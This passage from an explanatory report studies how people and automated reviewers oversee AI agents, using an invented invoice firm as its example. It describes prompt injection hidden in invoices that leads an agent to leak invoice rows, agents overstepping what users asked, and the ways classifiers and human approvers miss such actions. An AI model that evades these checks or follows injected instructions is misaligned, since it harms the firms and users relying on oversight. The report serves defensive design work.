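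But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a person reviewing the disagreements might find it. This is a good reason to use a second worker to decide which cases need attention, rather than settling them by majority vote.

The remaining danger is that the workers all agree on a wrong answer, which then never reaches her. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. A company that sent every disagreement to a person would have referred 681 items and still accepted 29 errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so ordinary invoices should give better results. Still, if the judges had made their errors independently, almost none of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

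### Whether models favour their own work

A firm might use the same model to prepare and review payments. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-review with ten models, mostly on computer code and actions that agents take with tools. They had a model review the same work both in the conversation where it had appeared as the model's own and in a new conversation where the user presented it.

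When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, it scored the working code higher in about 99% of pairs of working and broken code. When it rated the code in the same response that contained it, this fell to 89%, mainly because it rated broken code too generously. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code it had written after following a prompt injection if it reviewed the code in the same conversation rather than a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. Letting the models reason more did not reliably help.

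Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, so where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than a label. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a similar result from four models that rated plans for defending computer networks. Across 108 comparisons, putting a model's own name on a plan did not change its rating on average.

The invoice firm can therefore avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for the reviewing agent and giving it the draft as new material. The firm should also test the agent on drafts produced by the same model. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much smaller, or absent, when models reviewed work by people or other models, so testing the agent on invoices processed by clerks could make it look more reliable than it is.

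Researchers agree less on whether models prefer their own answers when comparing them with others. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every model tested on images and text favoured its own output to some degree, and that models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour one another. If so, two models with different names may still be too similar to check each other impartially.

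Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think most of the apparent bias comes from uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason. To separate this from real favouritism, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring itself.

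This comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference the researchers measured when they reproduced four earlier studies. Some bias remained in about half of the experiments. The invoice firm could remove any self-preference by using a different model as the reviewer, but that would not help if both models found the invoice equally hard.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of AI and people sharing this kind of work comes from medicine. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each breast cancer scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' workload without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI support.

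Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself. The radiologists saw the score before they read the scan. For scans that scored 8 or more, they first looked at the images alone and then at marks the AI had placed on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong.

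*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection and workload results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the later results, including "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear scan, either before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one.

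| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Interval cancers matter most because they include cancers that the screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI-supported method passed.

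MASAI is strong evidence for this combination, but it did not test independent checkers. The radiologists knew the AI's score, and in both groups the second reader could see the first reader's verdict. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of choosing which scans got two readers from the benefit of the AI's marks. The results may be partly because the AI and the radiologists miss different cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same software gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, even though only about a tenth of all scans get that score.

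### From scans to invoices

Giving the riskiest cases a second reading would work fairly well for invoices too. If the invoice firm had two clerks read every invoice, it could follow MASAI by having one clerk read 360 of them and two read the other 40, which would cut readings from 800 to 440. But a radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it does not support paying routine invoices without human review.

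Companies could also copy the way the researchers measured mistakes. They could not count missed cancers at the time of screening, so they waited for later diagnoses. Similarly, the invoice firm would have to trace bad payments that came to light through suppliers' complaints and audits, and ideally assign invoices at random to the old and new methods. It would need many invoices, because bad payments in the invented figures for the firm are about as rare as cancer was in the trial, where the estimate for interval cancers was imprecise even with more than 100,000 women.

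Other features of the trial have no clear equivalent in supervising agents. The software did one narrow task, and its developer had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for the cancers. Its version did not change during the trial, whereas a vendor may change an agent's model at any time. Most of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year, so they had the skill to disagree with the AI. The trial also involved no one who, like a fraudster, would adapt to get past the check.

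The software also only advised radiologists, who decided whether to call a woman back. An unnecessary callback means an anxious wait and more tests, but a high score from the AI does not trigger one by itself. An agent with access to a company's bank account, by contrast, can make a mistaken payment directly.

### When agents approve each other

A second agent can satisfy a rule that two parties must agree, yet provide little check. The invoice firm might have a separately named approving agent approve the matching agent's drafts. If both use the same model and read the same documents, they may make most of the same mistakes. If the matching agent also writes the approving agent's instructions, it can in effect approve its own work.

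Agents can fail together without conspiring. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that is lenient towards its own work can have much the same effect as one that deliberately covers for itself. Fraud makes matters worse, because an instruction hidden in an invoice reaches every agent that reads it, and a fraudster can keep adjusting the invoice until it fools both an agent and the one checking it. The correlations that researchers measure on ordinary questions may therefore understate how often two agents fail together under attack.

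The usual reply is to use different models. This removes the bias towards the model's own work, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that leading models still share many errors. Giving the agents separate evidence probably helps more. If the approving agent checks the warehouse's delivery record and the bank account history, and never reads the invoice or the matching agent's explanation, text hidden in the invoice has no direct way to reach it. The software would give it only the amount, account number and order number. Checking the delivery record would also catch a bill for goods that never arrived.

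Separate credentials stop one agent from using the other's authority, but they don't stop both agents from making the same mistake. The firm should also have ordinary software send each draft to the approving agent, so that the matching agent cannot choose its reviewer, add instructions or try again after a refusal. It is still unclear how well these measures would work together against agents that cooperate to evade them.

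The last reply is to have a person approve the payment at the end. But if her screen shows that two agents have already agreed, she may count this as two confirmations when it is worth only a little more than one.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

A human checker who sees the AI's answer before forming her own is not fully independent of it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The most experienced readers did not change their ratings, but each group made only 30 readings in each condition.

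The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment in which experience did not fully protect people from wrong suggestions. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, depending on their experience. This shows that a person's misses can become strongly correlated with the AI's once she has seen its answer. The figures do not measure how often radiologists go wrong with a real system, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong.

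How a company combines AI and human review can therefore affect the human's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes AI that reads separately, AI that sorts cases beforehand and AI that advises a radiologist before she decides. Advice interacts most with her judgement, but sorting can affect it too, because a reader who knows that a pile contains more cancers may become quicker to suspect one. At the invoice firm, a pile marked "low risk" could make a clerk slower to suspect a problem.

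Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the readings separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This closely resembles having two workers process the same invoice and a person handle the differences. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no difference to 9% more. It also warns against pooling this result with MASAI's, since the two trials addressed different questions.

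The invoice firm could hide the agents' answers until the manager has entered the account number and amount from the original documents herself. Doing this for all 400 invoices would take at least as long as checking them without AI, but the firm could require it for large payments and a small random sample of the rest. It could also include some invoices with known errors in both these blind checks and her ordinary ones. If she finds many more of the errors when she cannot see the agents' answers, her ordinary approvals depend heavily on the agents being right.

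## The view that people should handle exceptions, not every action

An agent can prepare 400 payments before lunch, but the finance manager has only one working day to check them. Critics of routine approval would let ordinary actions go ahead without approval, while people set the limits, decide unusual cases and check some of the results afterwards. Most of these critics still want a person to decide before the agent takes a serious action that is hard to undo. They disagree with supporters of a stop before every commitment mainly about small and routine commitments.

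### The case against routine approval

Many of the critics sell agents or advise companies that do. One is an executive at Basware, which makes invoice software. The executive argues in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that someone who receives a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime, with no explanation of why they need her attention, is clicking through them without reviewing them.

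Anthropic's figures for its coding agent are consistent with this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. These rates don't prove that people approve commands without reading them, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. Users' settings are stronger evidence. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

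Critics also say that routine approval blurs responsibility. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a chief technology officer at the networking vendor Extreme Networks writes that once approval becomes a ritual, it is hard to say who was responsible for an outage. The executive also thinks reviewing every action cancels much of the benefit of automation.

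Jason Bloomberg, whose firm Intellyx advises technology vendors, makes similar criticisms in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), but he thinks agents should assist people and never make decisions that directly affect the business. The weakness of routine approval therefore does not by itself show that agents should act alone.

Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, uses agents to write software. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, he says they can produce dozens of pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. He expects that if 99% are fine, reviewers will get used to approving them and miss the one they should question. He is building other agents to pick out what a person should inspect. He would keep people in charge of anything the company cannot undo, and of ordering systems that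 outsiders can abuse. His example is a Taco Bell drive-through where students asked an AI agent for 18,000 free cups of water.

### Authority earned in steps

Basware's executive proposes giving an agent more authority as it proves reliable. An "Advisor" only recommends actions. A "Collaborator" acts within agreed thresholds, and a person reviews the exceptions. An "Operator" works alone within tested limits. The invoice agent might start by recommending payments, then release those under £500 to existing suppliers, and later handle all routine bills from those suppliers. If its accuracy fell, it would lose authority. According to TechRadar's article, very few companies plan how to take authority back from an agent, although most plan how to expand it.

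A firm has to check far more payments to show that an agent's errors are very rare than to show that they are fairly rare. If one payment in 200 were wrong, the firm would see 600 correct payments in a row only about 5% of the time, so a run of 600 is fairly good evidence that the agent's error rate is lower than that. Checking those payments at two minutes each would take about 20 hours. To show in the same way that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the firm would have to check 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours. Neither record would be much evidence of how the agent would handle a new kind of invoice.

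The firm's measure of success also matters. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a user's past decisions how often to ask. After a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the agent asked less often and began some low-risk plans without approval. It still stopped at signs of serious risk, such as a change to a security-sensitive file. But a high approval rate may only mean that the user has stopped reading the requests. Basware's measures (accuracy and the amount of work people have to redo) are better evidence for giving an agent more authority.

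Once the agent works alone, the firm can check a sample of its payments afterwards. Suppose a clerk checks 20 of the day's 400 payments at random, which takes 40 minutes. If one payment in 200 is wrong, she finds a bad one about every ten working days. If an update raised the error rate to one in 20, each day's sample would have a 64% chance of containing an error. Sampling can show fairly quickly that the agent has become worse, but it misses 95% of bad payments.

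The clerk also needs complete records. The Extreme Networks executive imagines an agent that fixes a network fault overnight and makes three other changes that nobody told it to flag. The person who reads the log the next morning assumes all is well.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

A *standing rule* allows a certain kind of action every time, such as running a tool that tidies the layout of code. Standing rules greatly reduce the number of approval requests, but people often make the rules too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI found users who allow every command that starts with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

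Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission requests with an automatic check of each action. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Auto mode first allows actions that only read or search files, along with anything covered by a narrow standing rule. It ignores rules as broad as the "python" one. It then allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can usually undo these. Everything else, including most commands, goes to a *classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to allow the action. The classifier's quick first stage tends to block uncertain actions. If it blocks one, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.

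The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a document can reach it directly.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking a person.

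The second stage reduced false alarms in ordinary use from 8.5% of actions to 0.4%, but it raised the share of missed attempts to leak data from 1.8% to 5.7% in a test on 1,000 artificial examples. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

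Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In Apollo Research's tests with artificial attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did in an experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

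For another of its tests, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded, but this is limited evidence for auto mode, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks: only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks.

### How Codex decides

By default, OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a sandbox but must ask the user before going outside it, for example to use the internet. "Full Access" mode removes these limits. A third mode, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox but has a second agent review most requests to go outside it, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. Some requests, including those to control desktop applications, still go to the user.

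Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

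| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need no review | Reading, edits inside the project, narrow standing rules | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and proposed actions | Also the agent's updates and the results of its tools |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
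| Everyday requests refused | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of artificial data leaks | 0.7% of artificial prompt injections in selected categories |

These rates do not show which product is safer, because each company wrote its own tests. They also come from companies that benefit when customers let agents run longer. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

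Both companies describe limits to this approach. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewing agent does not check. OpenAI also lets a user overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing agent can refuse the retry too.

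### Trying an action before approving it

An automatic reviewer that reads only a command may not be able to tell what the command will do. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on the script it calls.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Caper that makes actions reversible by default. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command without internet access, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

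Wu and colleagues hid harmful behaviour inside tools in 102 tasks and made a harmless version of each task with the same request and command. With Caper, 7.8% of the harmful tasks ended in damage, compared with 71.6% without approval and 35.3% with the best existing system. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Without the report of what changed, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of them, so the report made its reviews both safer and less obstructive. Claude Code's auto mode left damage in 62.7% of the harmful tasks, although the researchers had to run it with another company's model as the classifier.

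The invoice firm could use this method for changes to its records. If an agent proposed a batch labelled "update supplier addresses", the firm could run it on a copy of the supplier file and see that it also changed 12 bank accounts. The method is less useful for payments, because restoring a saved copy doesn't bring the money back. The researchers also did not test Caper against an attacker who knew about it and could write a tool that behaves well during the trial run.

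### A model of a tiring reviewer

Automatic checks still leave the question of how often to ask a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse with each request. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after $\ell$ requests is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If $C$ is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Software that asks too rarely lets dangerous actions through itself, while software that asks too often wears out the reviewer.

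Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Requests before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating only some actions was safer than escalating all of them. This follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not measure real reviewers. Even so, the best policy sent most actions to a person, not only rare exceptions. The reviewer's stamina mattered more than the proportion escalated. Escalating the best proportion instead of everything cut the share of dangerous actions that got through by 13 to 17 percentage points, while raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 requests to 50 cut it by at least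 30. If the model is roughly right, the invoice firm might gain more from hiring a second reviewer than from adjusting its thresholds.

The software that chose what to escalate performed poorly on these actions. It used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and it could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model helped only slightly.

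Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of the harmless actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 harmless actions.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which actions are risky. Three raters labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and their agreement had a *Fleiss' kappa* of 0.52. This statistic compares the raters' actual agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would produce:

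$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means the raters agreed about 71% of the time. Researchers usually call a kappa of this size moderate.

However, Turan used a language model instead of human raters, having it play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The result shows how much a verdict depends on tolerance for risk, but not how often human managers would disagree. Turan also excludes fields such as bank fraud, where it eventually becomes clear whether a decision was right. Many invoice errors also become clear eventually, so the firm could check its software's and its manager's decisions against what happened.

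### What happened to review when output doubled

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied reviewers at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

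Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times the earlier level.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

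These figures imply that of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a written comment and 61 did not. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, of which about 65 received a comment and 245 did not. People were examining more code in total, but the number of pull requests without a comment had grown about fourfold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this pattern when agents' output grows faster than the capacity to check it.

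Quality did not obviously drop. The company did not reverse a larger share of accepted changes, and developers did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often. According to the study, these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Critics of routine approval can argue that the company lost little by reviewing less, but the study covers only one company and does not show whether reviewers gave their remaining attention to the riskiest code.

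The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. Among developers who run fleets of agents, however, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment.

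### What people miss when they see only exceptions

Defenders of routine approval reply that reviewers who see only exceptions cannot catch risks that the escalation rule misses. If the rule classes a bad payment as ordinary, for example, only a reviewer who approves every payment has any chance of noticing it.

According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers independently tested auto mode by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel a job without saying which one. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the 142 unsafe actions that followed. The published figures imply that 51 of these never reached the classifier because they were file edits, which auto mode allows without a check. A better classifier would not have stopped them, because the mistake was in the rule for what to send it. Anthropic has since changed auto mode,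 and everyday requests are probably clearer than the ones in the test.

Whether a manager stops more bad payments by reviewing only exceptions than by approving every payment depends heavily on the rule that selects the exceptions. If the rule sends her a share $g$ of the bad payments and she catches a share $d_e$ of those, she stops $g \times d_e$ of all bad payments. Suppose she catches 90% of the bad payments she sees when she has a few exceptions to study, and 60% when she has to approve everything. Handling only exceptions is better if the rule flags more than two-thirds of bad payments. She would stop about 75% with a rule that flagged 83%, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test of 52 real actions, but only 17% with one that flagged 19%, as in the independent test. Neither test involved payments, so the invoice firm would have to measure its own rule.

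The defenders also argue that people who see only rare exceptions get out of practice. If payments reached the manager as rarely as Codex's actions reached users in OpenAI's example, she would see about one every eight working days. Each would be a case the software could not settle, and she would have few recent ordinary invoices to compare it with. Bloomberg makes the related point in SiliconANGLE that problems are more likely to slip through as people's role shrinks to occasional exceptions. This is a prediction and isn't based on a measurement of lost skill.

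The firm can reduce both problems by having the manager check 20 randomly chosen ordinary payments each day before the money goes out. She would stay in practice and might find kinds of error the rule does not recognise. The named owner that COSO recommends for every AI tool should answer for this rule too, because nobody will have approved most of the payments individually.

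## Whether human reviewers catch harmful actions

The calculations so far assume that the finance manager catches 60% or 90% of the bad payments she sees. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often people stop a harmful action by an AI agent. With the best approval screen in these experiments, volunteers stopped about three-quarters of harmful requests. When people were busy with a task and had not been told to expect an attack, fewer than one in ten noticed it.

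### A harmless-looking step

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that could easily happen at the invoice firm. (This team is not the Hossain, Yousefi and Lim who tested AI judges.) A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

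A manager who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To discover the problem, she has to connect the request with the earlier copying and the user's original instruction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A request to send the file to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, because she could see the problem from the request alone.

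A policy gate that checks each request separately would also miss the cumulative violation, just as separate reviews of two platforms would miss the conflict in the email agent's permissions.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen would help people catch malicious requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice trials, each person approved or denied 12 requests involving email, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, and the study collected 960 decisions in total.

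The plain screen gave a short description of the action. Another screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen but highlighted the relevant events and combined them in a statement just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement described the attachment as coming from raw invoice rows and going to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction.

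| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers with the plain screen approved more than half of the harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information by consequence was associated with a further drop in these approvals of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the experiment does not establish that the consequence screen stops more harmful requests than a full log. The consequence screen saved about five seconds per decision, though the plausible range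 for that saving almost reaches zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, which is another reason for caution.

Reviewers with more information also refused more legitimate requests. Some may have become more suspicious, but that cannot explain all the additional refusals, because the share of correct decisions rose from 68.3% with the plain screen to 80.8% with the consequence screen.

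The consequence screen did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that the agent made from a second file, which it had made from a third. A small diagram of where the data came from might work better, but Hossain and colleagues have not tested one.

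### What changes when harmful requests are rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, compared with one payment in 200 in the invented figures for the invoice firm. This makes a large difference to what a refusal means. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and reviewers approve a share $u$ of the harmful requests and a share $v$ of the legitimate ones, the share of refusals that are justified is

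$$\frac{p(1-u)}{p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-v)}$$

With the consequence screen, 84% of refusals in the experiment were justified. If only one request in 200 were harmful, 2.6% of the same reviewers' refusals would be justified. On a day with 400 invoices, two of them bad, a manager using the consequence screen would stop about 1.5 bad invoices and refuse about 56 good ones. With the plain screen, she would stop 0.9 bad invoices and refuse 33 good ones. Sorting out the 56 good invoices would take a clerk nearly two hours at two minutes each.

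In practice, the rates would probably change, because a manager who learns that nearly all of her refusals were mistakes is likely to refuse less often and then miss more bad payments. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future experiments vary how common violations are.

### How long the reviews take

Suppose the invoice firm's agents make 500 requests a day, consisting of 400 payments and 100 messages or changes to records. With the full log, reviewing them would take

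$$500 \times 38.6 \text{ seconds} = 19{,}300 \text{ seconds} \approx 5.4 \text{ hours}$$

Reviewing every request would take the manager 2.3 hours a day with the plain screen, at 16.3 seconds each, and 4.6 hours with the consequence screen. She could just about read a full log for every request if she did little else. Using the plain screen would take three hours a day less than reading full logs, but volunteers who used it approved most of the harmful requests.

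The real totals would probably be higher, because the times are medians and a few difficult cases usually pull the average above the median. The volunteers also had everything they needed on one screen. The two minutes per invoice assumed earlier allow for opening and comparing the documents.

If the volunteers' rates applied, replacing the plain screen with the consequence screen would take the manager another 2.3 hours a day and stop about 0.8 more harmful actions. That is about three hours for each action stopped, plus the time to sort out the extra refusals. This would be a good use of her time to stop a £4,800 payment to a thief, but not to stop a duplicate order for stationery. The firm could reserve the consequence screen for the riskiest requests. Fifty of them would take about 28 minutes.

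### Letting people set rules in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of requests if the rules people write decide which actions are allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

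One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The group that decided every case blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, the group with automatic review blocked 53.9%, and the group with standing rules blocked only about 40%. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the case-by-case group remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for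 multiple comparisons.

Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that the agent carried out under standing rules when the agent asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

When the agent did ask, people with standing rules approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% in the case-by-case group and 46.1% in the group with automatic review. Part of this gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" did not see the requests they had ruled out. This cannot explain why the standing-rules group as a whole blocked less, since that result counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. The experiment does not show the reason. In 56 cases, the agent asked to do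 something unwanted that the participant had earlier said it should never do, and the participant approved 24 of them.

Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only. Results were similar for the 94 people in the original sample, with standing rules blocking 25 points less than case-by-case approval.

A more serious problem is that an action beyond the task isn't necessarily harmful. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, and no real money was at stake. The approval rates therefore don't measure how often people miss harmful actions. But a company is right to worry about its staff doing the same, since an employee who approves a useful-looking extra is spending the company's money.

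The results also bear on the view that people should handle only exceptions. The reviewing model flagged every unwanted action, which is the best that any escalation rule can do, and people still approved nearly half of them. Standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people did not become stricter with fewer decisions to make, although the reduction is probably too small to test that idea properly. The rules also did not reliably reduce the total time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

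### Checking an agent's work through a summary

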